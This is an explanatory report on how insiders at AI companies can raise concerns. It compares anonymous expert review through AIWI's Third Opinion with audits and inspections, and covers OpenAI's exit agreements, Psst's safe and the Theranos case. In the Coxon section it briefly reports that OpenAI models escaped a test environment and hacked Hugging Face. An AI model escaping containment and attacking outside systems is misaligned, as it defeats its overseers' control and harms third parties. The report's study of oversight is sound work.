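# Confidential expert review of insiders' concerns at AI companies, compared with audit and inspection

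## Three outside checks on AI companies, and why insiders stay silent

Confidential expert review is an informal way to assess a concern about an AI company. Someone who works or used to work there describes what they have seen without revealing the company's secrets, and independent experts judge how serious it sounds. The company takes no part, and an intermediary protects the insider's identity. The practice is new in AI, where the Third Opinion service offers it. Third-party audit and regulatory inspection are two more formal checks.

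All three checks exist because a frontier AI developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, knows far more than anyone else about how it tested a model and what went wrong. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) described "systemic opacity in key areas" across the industry and advised the state's lawmakers to "trust but verify". It recommended whistleblower protections and third-party evaluation, among other tools, since both can reveal more than companies choose to publish.

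An insider is a current or former employee or contractor with non-public knowledge of a company. A whistleblower is an insider who reports suspected danger or wrongdoing to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the company. Many insiders have noticed something but do not know whether it matters, and they may never become whistleblowers.

Confidential expert review is meant for people in that position. Independent experts informally assess an insider's concern, and an organisation called the intermediary passes questions and answers between the insider and the experts. In a third-party audit, a body outside both the company and the state assesses the company, usually on terms the company has agreed to. In a regulatory inspection, a public authority examines the company and can demand access and penalise refusal.

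### Four questions to ask of any check

| | Who starts it? | What evidence do the reviewers see? | Who can compel access? | Who hears the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential expert review | An insider | A description, without secrets or identifying details | Nobody | The insider, who may take it further |
| Third-party audit | Usually the company, sometimes because a law or contract requires it | The documents, systems and staff that the terms cover | Normally nobody, beyond what the terms or a law provide | The company, and the public as far as the terms allow |
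| Regulatory inspection | A public authority, on its own plan or after a tip | Whatever the law entitles the authority to demand | The authority | The authority and the company, and the public where the law provides for it |

The checks differ most in whether they can compel a company to cooperate. An auditor may see far more than an outside expert does, but the company can usually decline the auditor's next request. A public body can compel cooperation, which an auditor working under contract cannot, and sometimes the threat is enough. Before a New York City Council hearing on AI in October 2026, the office of the council's speaker, Julie Menin, warned OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that they could face subpoenas, and all three agreed to send representatives, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. SpaceX's AI unit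 did not comply with the council's requests, and Menin said she would ask a judge to enforce a subpoena against it. The hearing still fell well short of an inspection, because the council got testimony rather than files.

Of the three checks, expert review has the least access but is the easiest to start. An insider needs nobody's permission to use it, so they can do so at the first doubt, well before an authority would have grounds to open a case. However, only the insider receives the experts' answer. Even if the experts find the concern serious, nothing follows unless the insider acts on their answer, for example by taking a better-informed complaint to a regulator.

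### What a check might establish

Suppose, to take an invented case, that an insider believes a company cut a safety test from two weeks to two days before it released a model. That one worry can contain four separate claims:

- A practice falls below what specialists accept. Two days is too short for a test of this kind. Experts can judge this from a description, without knowing which company it concerns.
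- An event happened. The company really did cut the test, for this model. Establishing that takes records or witnesses.
- A company's statement is false. The company told the public that it had run the full test. A reviewer needs the records and also the exact wording of the statement.
- The company broke a rule. Some law or binding commitment required the longer test. This takes the facts plus a reading of the rule, and only a court or an authority can give the answer legal force.

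One of these claims can be true without the others more often than one might expect. Allowing two days for a test may be reckless even though no law mentions the test, and a company may misdescribe a test that specialists think is worthless anyway. Confidential expert review is suited to the claim about specialists' standards but can do little with the others, because the experts have only the insider's account of the facts. They can therefore say only that the company's conduct would be a serious matter if that account is accurate.

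### Why insiders stay silent

The obvious reason insiders stay silent is that they are bound by contracts, mainly of two kinds. A confidentiality agreement forbids someone to disclose the company's non-public information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids them to criticise the company, even on the basis of public facts. A person can be bound by one without being bound by the other.

To check a safety concern, an outsider may need to know how the company trained the model, how much computing power it used, or which test the model failed. These are often the details competitors would most like to have. An insider who wants to be believed may therefore have to reveal trade secrets that the company has a legitimate reason to protect.

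Money can also keep insiders silent. Equity, meaning shares or rights to shares, often makes up most of a technology worker's pay, according to Business Insider's *Despite recent apologies and reassurances, documents leaked to Vox show OpenAI pressured* (2024), and employees accept lower starting salaries in the hope of a large gain later. Equity usually vests, or becomes the employee's own, only after a period of service, so employees who leave early lose the part that has not vested.

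Insiders also fear for their careers. OpenAI fired researchers in 2026, allegedly for sharing information about rogue AI agents, according to Dugan in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*. Those who speak up also risk looking foolish. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for AI regulation, said in a New York Times article carried by The Irish Times that people had long kept quiet in public for fear of seeming too alarmist or extreme.

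Along with that fear, insiders may doubt their own judgement. Few people understand how companies train frontier models, and many of them work for the same handful of companies. An insider who is unsure whether a result is alarming may have nobody to ask. Asking colleagues would expose the doubt, and an outside specialist would need details that the insider has promised not to reveal. A lawyer can explain what the contract permits but probably not whether the worry makes technical sense. Expert review addresses this doubt fairly directly, but it does not help someone whose savings depend on staying quiet.

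### OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

OpenAI's departure paperwork combined several of these pressures in one document. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked for two years on the company's governance and safety teams, announced in April 2024 that he was leaving. On 11 May he wrote in a comment on the online forum LessWrong that he had refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left. The equity he believed he had given up was about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets put it at $1.7 million to $2 million, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, an organisation that supports insiders at AI companies.

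Six days later the journalist Kelsey Piper published the terms in Vox. In the passage that Willison (2024) quotes, Piper reported that the agreement barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and that even admitting the agreement existed would breach it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. OpenAI appears to have used such terms since 2017. The secrecy clause largely explains why outsiders had not heard of them, because those who signed could not talk and the news had to come from someone who had refused.

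OpenAI quickly backed down. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces an apology from its chief executive, Sam Altman. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the provision should not have been in any document, and that he had not known about it. OpenAI also confirmed in a memo to former employees that their equity was safe whether or not they had signed. CNBC saw the memo, and the LessWrong post *OpenAI fallout* quotes it. The company promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard paperwork and to release people from existing ones, except where the obligation was mutual.

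This episode involved all four kinds of claim, with different outcomes. Leaked documents established that the agreements existed and what they threatened. Altman conceded that the practice was unacceptable. It is less clear whether his statement that he hadn't known was true, since Vox reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on the equity provisions. Whistleblowers from OpenAI complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission in July 2024 that the agreements violated federal whistleblower law, but the public record shows no subsequent action. The terms came to light because one employee was willing to lose most of what he owned and a reporter obtained the documents, without the involvement of any auditor or inspector.

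The affair drew other insiders together. On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They described risks that ran from deeper inequality to a loss of control over AI systems that could end in human extinction, and they argued that confidentiality agreements kept them from telling the public what they knew. They asked AI companies to

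- stop enforcing agreements that prevent criticism,
- create anonymous ways to report concerns,
- support a culture of open criticism, and
- refrain from retaliating against employees who share confidential information about risks.

The letter's signatures are themselves evidence that insiders are reluctant to speak openly. Six of the thirteen signatories withheld their names, and four of those six worked at OpenAI at the time. No current OpenAI employee signed by name, although the company had promised two weeks earlier to stop penalising its critics. OpenAI responded that staff could raise concerns anonymously on a 24-hour line. Daniel Ziegler, one of the signatories, told CNN that it was very hard to tell from the outside how seriously the company took its commitments.

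Some of what the signatories wanted has since happened. Anthropic, which had used similar terms in its severance agreements, said in July 2024 that it had been removing them and would not enforce the old ones. In October 2024, OpenAI published its internal policy on raising concerns, which prohibits retaliation and affirms the right to report to government agencies. AIWI objects that this protection may not be legally binding, and that it is unclear how independent the people who handle reports are from the company's lawyers and executives. California passed a law in 2025 that protects some AI whistleblowers, and a federal bill is still before Congress.

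The improvement is uneven across the industry. In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute's scorecard, the AI Safety Index, gave Anthropic ten out of ten for stating explicitly that its agreements cannot block whistleblowing about safety. OpenAI and Google each got seven, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers got zero. It is also hard to know how many people OpenAI's promise has freed in practice. More than 500 may have signed the old agreements, and five have said publicly that the company released them. Most of the others may have been released too and seen no reason to announce it.

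The reforms dealt mainly with non-disparagement and left ordinary confidentiality obligations in place. Kokotajlo pointed out that he was "still not completely free to speak" because of what he had signed when he joined. An insider who left a leading company after 2024 could therefore expect to be able to say that it was behaving badly, but to have much more trouble showing how.

### Jacob Coxon's open warning

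Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Briton, left under roughly those conditions. He had spent about three years working on pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced his resignation on X. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, and he accused both of racing towards AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives".

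The posts spread much further than earlier warnings had. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that they passed 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for a very similar message from Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024. Colleagues still in their jobs backed Coxon under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", in a post quoted in The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind also spoke up, and some employees pressed their executives for a pause.

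Within a week Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed with it. Amodei also called for independent auditors of AI models, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI leaders clash over safety fears*. In October Coxon testified before the New York City Council. The council was considering bills to require third-party approval of AI systems in the city and to give whistleblowers a share of fines (KSAT, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*, 2026). That same month Anthropic filed for its stock-market listing. Mowshowitz's reading, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), is that the company will accept embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with nearly an employee's access, but will not slow down unless the whole industry does.

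It is hard to say how much of this Coxon caused. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had already signed a letter about pacing development, after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Public opinion had been turning against data centres since the spring. OpenAI postponed its share offering, citing safety. Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* leaves open whether Coxon's posts caused the delay or only prompted OpenAI to announce one it had planned anyway. Anthropic went ahead with its listing in November.

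The posts gave specialists very little to examine, because Coxon released no documents or internal data. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that there were no emails, screenshots or specific examples for the public or regulators to act on, and quoted the journalist Ian Krietzberg's view that this was not whistleblowing, since Coxon had revealed nothing non-public about either company. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon himself said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners later.

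Of the four kinds of claim, Coxon's warning clearly made none, since it cited no particular event, false statement or broken rule. "Not acting responsibly" does sound like a claim that a practice falls below an accepted standard, but Coxon did not describe a practice precisely enough for anyone to compare it with one. The rest was a forecast, and experts could only say whether they shared it. The one exception was Coxon's statement that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. This is a claim about what people think, and Hubinger and others largely confirmed it, though not always on the same timescale. Their agreement is good evidence that the fear is sincere and weaker evidence that it is correct. The number of views is no evidence that it is correct, as Lichtenberg points out, because a true warning and a false one can spread in the same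 way.

Forlini suggests that a warning with few details makes it easier for other researchers to speak, because they do not feel they must prove a case first. The named colleagues who came forward that week fit this idea, though some might have spoken anyway.

In November, Coxon said that a slide from Anthropic's presentation to investors had been an important factor in his decision to leave, according to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida* (2026). The slide charts a "compute multiplier" for pre-training from July 2024 to October 2026. A multiplier of 4 means that the company can train the same model with a quarter of the computing power. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so steady exponential progress would appear as a straight line, and an upward bend would mean that progress is speeding up. Coxon read the curve as speeding up. However, the axis has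 no numbers, so a reader can see the shape of the curve but not the size of the improvement, and a footnote describes the position of the points as approximate and purely illustrative.

Specialists disagreed about the footnote. Omar Khattab of MIT thought it made the chart meaningless, while a former Anthropic engineer called it routine legal wording and took the chart seriously. Anthropic did not comment. Coxon said he wished he could discuss the absolute figures but would not break his confidentiality agreement. With those figures, both specialists could have seen how much training had improved.

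## Third Opinion: anonymous questions to independent experts

OAISIS, a non-profit project based in Berlin, launched Third Opinion as a free service in December 2024 and later renamed itself the AI Whistleblower Initiative, or AIWI. Its founders, Karl Koch and Maximilian Nebl, are former technology entrepreneurs. One of the insiders who had spoken out about OpenAI earlier in 2024 helped them develop the service.

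Third Opinion is meant for insiders who doubt their own judgement. A survey by Koch's organisation provides some evidence that this doubt is common. In an August 2025 interview for *The Cognitive Revolution* podcast episode "The AI Whistleblower Initiative", Koch said that about half of the AI company employees who had responded had little confidence in their ability to judge risks. None was confident that a government would understand a concern and act on it.

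These percentages are rough. Koch did not say how many people answered, and the organisation spread the survey partly through its own contacts. He also mentioned a senior safety employee who rated this difficulty as an extremely high barrier to speaking up, while junior staff often rated it lower. If that holds more widely, the people best placed to recognise a danger may be the least sure of themselves, though Koch warned that the pattern could reflect a small sample.

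### How the process works

The insider first writes a question that contains no confidential information and nothing that could identify them or their employer. They submit it over Tor, a network that hides a user's location by passing traffic through several computers. According to AIWI's *Third Opinion*, the form is hosted on an encrypted server in Germany and runs on GlobaLeaks, open-source software that newsrooms and non-profits use to receive sensitive material. The system stores no email addresses, so it cannot notify the insider of a reply. The insider receives login details and has to keep checking for one.

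Much of the security depends on the insider. AIWI tells them to stay off work computers and, if possible, to connect from a café or another public network they rarely use. It also suggests running a language model on their own machine to rewrite the question, in case a colleague would recognise their writing style.

AIWI's staff then offer a call over anonymous software, with the camera off and no real names, to help the insider clarify the question and work out who could answer it. They probably have no suitable expert waiting, so they try to recruit people for each question, but don't promise to find anyone. Insiders can suggest specialists they would not dare to approach directly. An expert might be an academic, an independent researcher, a think-tank employee or a lawyer, but must have no meaningful involvement with the insider's organisation or a related one.

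Experts must accept confidentiality terms before they see the question. The terms forbid them to share the question, the answers or the fact that they received anything through Third Opinion. They may let the question influence their own research and publications, as long as nobody can trace that influence back to the conversation. AIWI argues that a stricter rule would not be feasible, because anyone qualified to answer is very likely already working on the subject. Experts must never advise an insider to break a contract. By default the insider does not learn the experts' names, but an expert can agree to be identified, and an insider can refuse to let the question go to anonymous experts.

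The staff pass the answers back through the same tool and relay any follow-up questions from the insider. If there is time and everyone agrees, they can add a Delphi round, in which the experts see one another's answers and may revise their own. The exchange can take weeks. Afterwards the insider can stop or ask for an introduction to an organisation that gives legal support. AIWI does nothing with a question unless the insider consents, and it deletes the conversation after 21 days of inactivity.

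### Tom and the unpublished tests

AIWI illustrates the service with Tom, an invented employee of "Omega AI Labs". Tom notices that the company does not publish its evals, the tests it runs on its models. He thinks a company of that size perhaps should, but he may be overreacting, and he does not want outsiders to learn what his employer does. So he asks, "Should my lab publish their model evals?"

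An expert who knows nothing about the lab can hardly answer that question. On a call, the staff help Tom replace it with more careful ones. What should a lab consider when deciding whether to publish tests of its models' capabilities? When should it publish them, and when should it withhold them? What have leading labs done in public? Tom names two researchers he would like to hear from, and the staff add a third. They gather the answers over three weeks, and Tom uses them to argue for a change of policy within his team.

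Tom ends up with a threshold question, which asks under what conditions a practice would be worrying without saying that it is happening. Because the expert and the insider cannot safely pool what they know, the question divides the work between them. The expert can say "if X, this is serious", leaving the insider, who alone knows whether X holds, to draw the conclusion.

AIWI's example does not include the experts' answers, but an expert might reply that a lab can reasonably withhold results that would help someone build a weapon, and that withholding becomes serious if the lab has promised to publish or if the tests revealed a new danger. Tom can compare each of those conditions with what he has seen, without the expert learning which of them apply.

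The answer can therefore help Tom decide what to do, but it doesn't prove to anyone else that his account is true. A journalist or regulator who read the entire exchange would learn what a specialist thinks about unpublished tests, but would have no more reason than before to believe that a particular lab had kept its tests secret. Tom can also go wrong, because the experts cannot correct him if he has misunderstood what his company promised.

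AIWI gives templates for other threshold questions. An insider can ask which signs in a given area would call for immediate escalation, or how worrying a behaviour would be in a given context and what would make it more worrying. They can also ask what is standard among leading companies, though experts will answer only from public information. One sample question is what form of non-disparagement agreement would be out of line with the market or possibly illegal, especially in an exit agreement that affects vested equity. This is recognisably the OpenAI case, and it suits the method well because an employment lawyer could judge such a clause without knowing which company wrote it.

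The service accepts questions on a wide range of subjects, as long as they concern frontier AI and the worry behind them is not yet public. AIWI's examples range in scale from a company that fails to follow up on problems found by its red team, the people who attack a model to expose its flaws, to a company making rapid progress in automating AI research without oversight or any plan to inform the public. Experts would probably find the red-team question easier, because other industries have long experience of ignored test results. Automated AI research has few precedents, so an expert's opinion about it may be closer to a forecast.

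### How far an answer should move the insider

This example uses invented numbers to show how informative an expert's answer is. Suppose an insider thinks there is a 30% chance that a practice at their company is unacceptable. The expert they consult calls 80% of unacceptable practices serious, but also calls 20% of acceptable ones serious.

Imagine 100 insiders in the same position. For 30 of them the practice is unacceptable, and the expert says "serious" to 24. For the other 70 it is acceptable, but the expert still says "serious" to 14. Of the 38 insiders who hear "serious", 24 are right to worry, so an insider who gets this answer should raise their estimate from 30% to 24/38, or about 63%.

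Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result more quickly:

odds after the answer = odds before × (rate of "serious" when unacceptable ÷ rate of "serious" when acceptable)

The insider starts with odds of 3 to 7. The expert's rates give a ratio of 80 to 20, or 4. One answer of "serious" therefore raises the odds to 12 to 7, a probability of 63%. If another expert independently agrees, the insider multiplies by 4 again and gets 48 to 7, or 87%.

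These figures hold only if the expert understood the situation. Removing identifying details may make the question so vague that experts say "serious" 60% of the time when the practice is unacceptable and 40% when it is not. The ratio then falls from 4 to 1.5, and the answers are much weaker evidence.

| What the insider hears | Chance that the practice is unacceptable, clear question | Chance that the practice is unacceptable, blurred question |
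|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30% | 30% |
| One expert says "serious" | 63% | 39% |
| Two independent experts say "serious" | 87% | 49% |
| One expert says "not serious" | 10% | 22% |

If the question is vague, two experts who agree leave the insider less certain than one expert who understood a clear question. It would take three or four matching answers to the vague question to provide the same certainty. Spending time on the wording is therefore probably more useful than spending it on finding another expert. A clear question also reassures people better, which matters because many worries will turn out to be unfounded.

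The insider may also be unsure of the facts. After hearing "serious" from two experts, an insider may be 87% sure that the practice, as described, is unacceptable. If the insider is only 70% sure that the description is accurate, and an inaccurate description would mean there is no problem, the chance of a real problem is 0.7 × 87%, or about 61%.

Two experts who share assumptions also add less than two who reached their views separately. Suppose that half the time the second expert gives the same verdict as the first because both learned to think about the subject in the same way. Two answers of "serious" then raise the insider's confidence that the concern is serious to 72%, instead of 87%. If the second expert always followed the first, it would stay at 63%, the level after one answer, however many experts with the same outlook were added.

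Frontier AI is a small field, and specialists who care enough about its risks to answer anonymous questions may hold similar views. Insiders also help choose the experts, and a worried insider may think first of researchers known to be worried. If an expert calls 95% of unacceptable practices "serious" but also 80% of acceptable ones, a "serious" from that expert would raise the insider's estimate that a practice is unacceptable only from 30% to 34%. The insider would do better to ask for at least one expert who often disagrees with the others.

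In a Delphi round, one expert can point out something another has missed, so the revised answers may well be better than the original ones. But the revised answers are no longer independent, and an insider who counted them as separate votes would become too confident. Showing the insider the original answers as well would reveal how much the experts agreed before the discussion.

### Weak points in the design

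Vague questions are the hardest problem to fix, because the details that make an answer useful are often the ones that could identify the insider. AIWI asks insiders to be as specific as they can while staying anonymous, and warns that a general question may get a generic reply or none. Follow-up questions let the insider add detail gradually, as they learn what the expert needs to know. But several messages that are harmless separately can together identify the insider.

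Koch estimates that only a few thousand people worldwide have the relevant inside knowledge. If the number is 3,000, for example, a question that reveals which of five equally large companies is involved narrows the possible senders to 600. A hint about the type of work might leave a tenth of those, and a reference to a result that only one in ten of them has seen would leave six. AIWI's test is whether a knowledgeable colleague reading the question could work out who sent it. AIWI tries to catch identifying clues before any expert sees them, but it cannot guarantee anonymity, and its staff may not know which details are rare inside a company they have never visited.

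Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, thinks Third Opinion would have helped him in late 2022, when he was one of perhaps two dozen outside testers trying GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release. The company gave him a version that was supposed to refuse harmful requests, and he found it trivially easy to break. He asked friends in the AI safety community whether he was right to be alarmed, then took his concern to a member of OpenAI's board. OpenAI dropped him from the programme because he had talked to outsiders. Labenz believes Third Opinion would have let him check his judgement without giving the company that reason to drop him, though it might still have done so because he went to a board member. He has since donated to AIWI and volunteered for it, so he is not a neutral source.

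His case also shows two of the service's limits. First, a precise question about the safety version of an unreleased model would have narrowed the possible askers to about two dozen people, and Labenz would have stood out among them because, by his own estimate, he did about a fifth of all the testing. Second, he was partly mistaken about the facts. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT a few weeks later, he realised that the company had better controls than it had been willing to show him. Experts who relied on his description would have made the same mistake, however well they reasoned.

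AIWI requires experts to be independent but does not guarantee that their assessments are correct. It asks insiders only what type of organisation they work for, which may not be enough to spot an expert who consults for that particular company. An insider who learns the expert's name can look for such ties, but by default no names are shared and the insider has to trust AIWI's screening.

Another risk, which the founders have acknowledged, is that a judge could force them to hand over conversations they have not yet deleted. Their main protection is to hold very little information. The system stores no email addresses, and the rules bar secrets from the questions. This works well for insiders who followed the rules, but less well for any who revealed a secret in a follow-up. Deleting conversations early also helps, although experts may have their own copies, and a promise of confidentiality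 would not normally excuse them from obeying a court order.

### No published figures on use

AIWI does not appear to have published how many people have used Third Opinion, how often it found an expert, or what insiders did with the answers. These figures are not on its website, and Koch did not give them in his long interview. AIWI also keeps a collection of 22 whistleblower cases with their outcomes, but this is not a count of Third Opinion's users. In July 2026, AIWI still offered the service and presented it as the first step in its support for insiders.

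The gap has innocent explanations. AIWI deletes its conversations and never learns what many insiders do next. A low number would also be hard to interpret because, as Labenz pointed out, nobody would need to call if AI companies behaved well and handled concerns properly. Koch guessed that the really critical cases might number in the dozens, so the service could be worth having even if it is rarely used.

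Still, AIWI could publish the yearly number of questions, the share answered and the typical wait without identifying anyone. It asks AI companies for similar figures. Koch wants them to publish how many reports their internal channels receive, how quickly they respond and how satisfied the whistleblowers are, and he argued in The Cognitive Revolution that a company that takes such a system seriously would already be measuring these things. Until AIWI publishes its own figures, the case for Third Opinion rests on its design and on endorsements. Labenz endorsed it, as did William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, in the launch announcement, OAISIS's *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments* (2024), but neither described having used it.

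Another drawback of the secrecy is that two people at one company could separately ask about the same practice, get cautious answers, and never learn that a colleague shared their worry.

### Psst's digital safe

Psst, a non-profit founded in September 2024, tries to solve that problem. Jennifer Gibson, a whistleblower lawyer and one of its founders, told TIME that several insiders may privately share a concern and never find out about one another, because nobody wants to risk everything by speaking first. In January 2025 Psst opened an online safe where technology and government workers can deposit what they know.

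The depositor writes a detailed description, which the safe encrypts, and then chooses what happens to it. Psst offers three options:

- A lawyer contacts the depositor straight away.
- The description stays encrypted until someone else deposits a related concern, and only then does a lawyer get in touch.
- The description stays private with a date stamp, in case the depositor wants to use it later.

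For now, Psst's lawyers look for matches by hand, using labels for the organisation, the department and the type of concern. When two deposits seem to match, a lawyer decrypts both to check and then contacts each person separately. Neither learns who the other is unless they both decide to work together.

A match can provide evidence about whether an event happened, which Third Opinion cannot. An incident is more likely to be real if two people describe it independently, but two experts commenting on one insider's account do not make it more likely. As with expert opinions, the value of a match depends on independence, so a match between colleagues who heard the same rumour would be weak evidence.

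*New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*, a November 2025 article from the Global Investigative Journalism Network, reported Psst figures showing that about 100 people had asked for support in the first year, 55 of them through the safe. The matching system had found at least one pair of related deposits. Most users wanted to speak to a lawyer immediately, so the feature that sets the safe apart had seen little use, and Gibson said Psst needed to make it better known. Related deposits would also be rare with only 55 spread over many employers and subjects, even if many workers shared the same worries.

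Some of the requests led to public action. Psst helped Attaullah Baig, the former head of security at WhatsApp, find a lawyer for a lawsuit that accuses Meta of ignoring serious security flaws. It also supported a whistleblower who exposed Microsoft's AI contracts with oil companies. These cases show that the organisation can take a concern to a court or a newspaper, but not how its other users fared.

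Psst's safe holds far more sensitive material than Third Opinion does, because it invites people to describe what they actually saw. Psst's lawyers have the decryption key, and TIME noted that an opponent could sue to get it. Psst promises to fight any such suit. It also says that an intruder would find only garbled code, but it leaves the company name and area of work unencrypted so that its lawyers can look for matches. At a small company, those two details might be enough to start a search for the source.

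Psst has worked with Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab on tools that would reduce the need to trust any one person. One splits each encrypted report into fragments and stores them on separate servers, which release the fragments only when enough matching reports have arrived. Another lets people prove they work for a company without giving their name, for example by confirming that their LinkedIn account lists a verified company email address.

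Third Opinion does not check whether its users work where they imply. This hardly matters when a user asks whether something would be serious if it were true, because the answer is the same even if the user invented it. Proof of employment becomes important when the user wants a lawyer, journalist or regulator to believe that it happened.

### What a lawyer can hear

Legal privilege is the main protection for people who use Psst. It generally lets a client and a lawyer keep confidential communications from an opponent when the purpose is legal advice. Users who ask to be contacted, either immediately or after a match, confirm to Psst that they intend to seek legal advice. Those who only store a private note don't confirm this, so privilege may not cover the note.

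Attorney-client privilege lets an insider speak much more freely to a lawyer than to a Third Opinion expert, including about which company is involved, what the documents say and what they signed. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, explain that the whistleblower exemption in the US Defend Trade Secrets Act covers disclosure to an attorney or a government official, or under seal in a court complaint. It does not cover disclosure to an outside AI researcher, so an insider who sends a trade secret to a Third Opinion expert could not rely on it, though other laws may protect some conversations with experts. Even if the expert is a lawyer, the insider should not count on privilege, because the lawyer is answering an anonymous hypothetical question and has not taken them on as a client.

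Privilege protects a conversation with a lawyer from being used in legal proceedings, but it does not stop an employer from working out who talked, and it offers little protection against an opponent who ignores the law. It also does not make up for lawyers' limited technical knowledge, which according to Koch often makes insiders hesitate to approach them.

Third Opinion comes before legal help in AIWI's process, which makes sense for someone who may have nothing to report. But AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) urges insiders to consult an independent lawyer before they escalate a high-stakes concern, even inside their own company. It cites research which found that internal whistleblowers account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This suggests that Tom, who takes the experts' advice straight to his team, is running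 more of a risk than the example implies. It does not show that internal reports are riskier than others, since most people start by reporting internally. Consulting a lawyer first would be worthwhile for someone with hidden evidence of a dangerous model, though perhaps not for someone concerned about unpublished test results.

An insider can get both kinds of advice. If they are still worried after hearing from the experts, AIWI helps them find a lawyer and, where the law permits, introduces the same experts to that lawyer. Koch says legal privilege then covers the experts' contribution. The experts can discuss confidential details that the original question had to leave out, and if the insider has documents, they may be able to examine the evidence for X instead of assuming X is true.

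## Theranos: an anonymous question, a failed inspection and a tip

Third Opinion has published no outcomes, but there is a well-documented case of an insider at Theranos, a Californian blood-testing start-up, who put an anonymous question to an expert. Elizabeth Holmes founded the company in 2003, and investors eventually valued it at $9 billion. It offered more than 240 blood tests and claimed it could work from a finger prick. Two young employees, Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung, came to doubt its machines and told public authorities. Theranos has since closed its laboratories, and a judge sentenced Holmes and her deputy, Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, to more than eleven years in prison each.

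### Shultz's question to New York

Theranos built its own analyser, the Edison. Its laboratory only ever ran twelve kinds of test on it, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Order and Amended Opinion* (2025), the federal appeals ruling that upheld the convictions. The laboratory ran the rest on other manufacturers' machines, some of which it had modified.

Shultz joined full time in September 2013, just after finishing a biology degree, to help check Edison tests before the laboratory used them on patients. He found that results varied widely when the team retested the same blood. According to one internal report, a test for a sexually transmitted disease caught 95% of infections, but in the two sets of experiments the report was based on, it caught 65% and 80%. These figures come from a Wall Street Journal profile that Daily Messenger (2016) reposted.

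He complained to the authorities about a different matter, Theranos's handling of proficiency testing. American laboratories must pass this testing, in which an accredited organisation sends them samples several times a year and compares their results with those of similar laboratories. Carreyrou (2015), in *Hot Startup Theranos Has Struggled With Its Blood-Test Technology*, reported that in early 2014 Theranos staff split some of these samples, ran one half on Edisons and the other on machines bought from other companies, and got different results for vitamin D, two thyroid hormones and prostate cancer. Former employees said Balwani then told them to keep the samples off the Edisons and report only the results from the bought machines. They also said the laboratory was routinely using Edisons for those four tests on patients.

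Federal rules require a laboratory to handle the samples "in the same manner as it tests patient specimens". One employee who had been reading the regulations asked Balwani which results to report. Balwani answered that he was irritated by "folks with no legal background taking legal positions". The reply was self-serving, but even senior laboratory staff who saw that the machines disagreed and read the rule could be unsure that they had understood it.

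In March 2014 someone calling himself Colin Ramirez wrote to New York State's public-health laboratory, alleging that Theranos might have manipulated its proficiency testing (PT). NPR (2022) identifies Shultz as the employee who contacted New York under an alias. Stephanie Shulman, who ran the state's programme for evaluating clinical laboratories, replied that the practices he described would violate state and federal requirements. She called them "a form of PT cheating" and referred him to the state's investigators.

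Shulman's answer was much like an answer to a threshold question, since she judged a description without having seen any Theranos records. But as a state official, she could point Shultz to people with the power to investigate, which an independent academic could not do. An official who learns of a possible violation may also feel bound to act on it, whereas Third Opinion's experts promise to keep the question to themselves.

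Shultz now knew that the practice was forbidden, if he had described it correctly, but nobody had proved that Theranos was doing it. The state received a formal complaint in April 2014 and forwarded it to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees clinical laboratories. Theranos later told Carreyrou that the Edison results came from leftover samples used for extra experiments, and that it had been open with regulators about its procedures. CMS finished its next visit to the laboratory about nineteen months after the complaint, and Theranos kept using Edisons to produce patients' results into 2015.

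Sworn testimony has since supported Shultz's description. Mark Pandori, a former laboratory director, testified that proficiency samples were run on machines Theranos had bought, while patients' samples were run on its own devices. Adam Rosendorff, another former laboratory director, said that management was unwilling to do the testing properly. But Shulman's opinion that the practice was a violation seems never to have become an official finding, and Theranos pointed out in a public statement in early 2016 that CMS had made no finding of cheating in proficiency testing.

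### The inspectors who did not see the Edison

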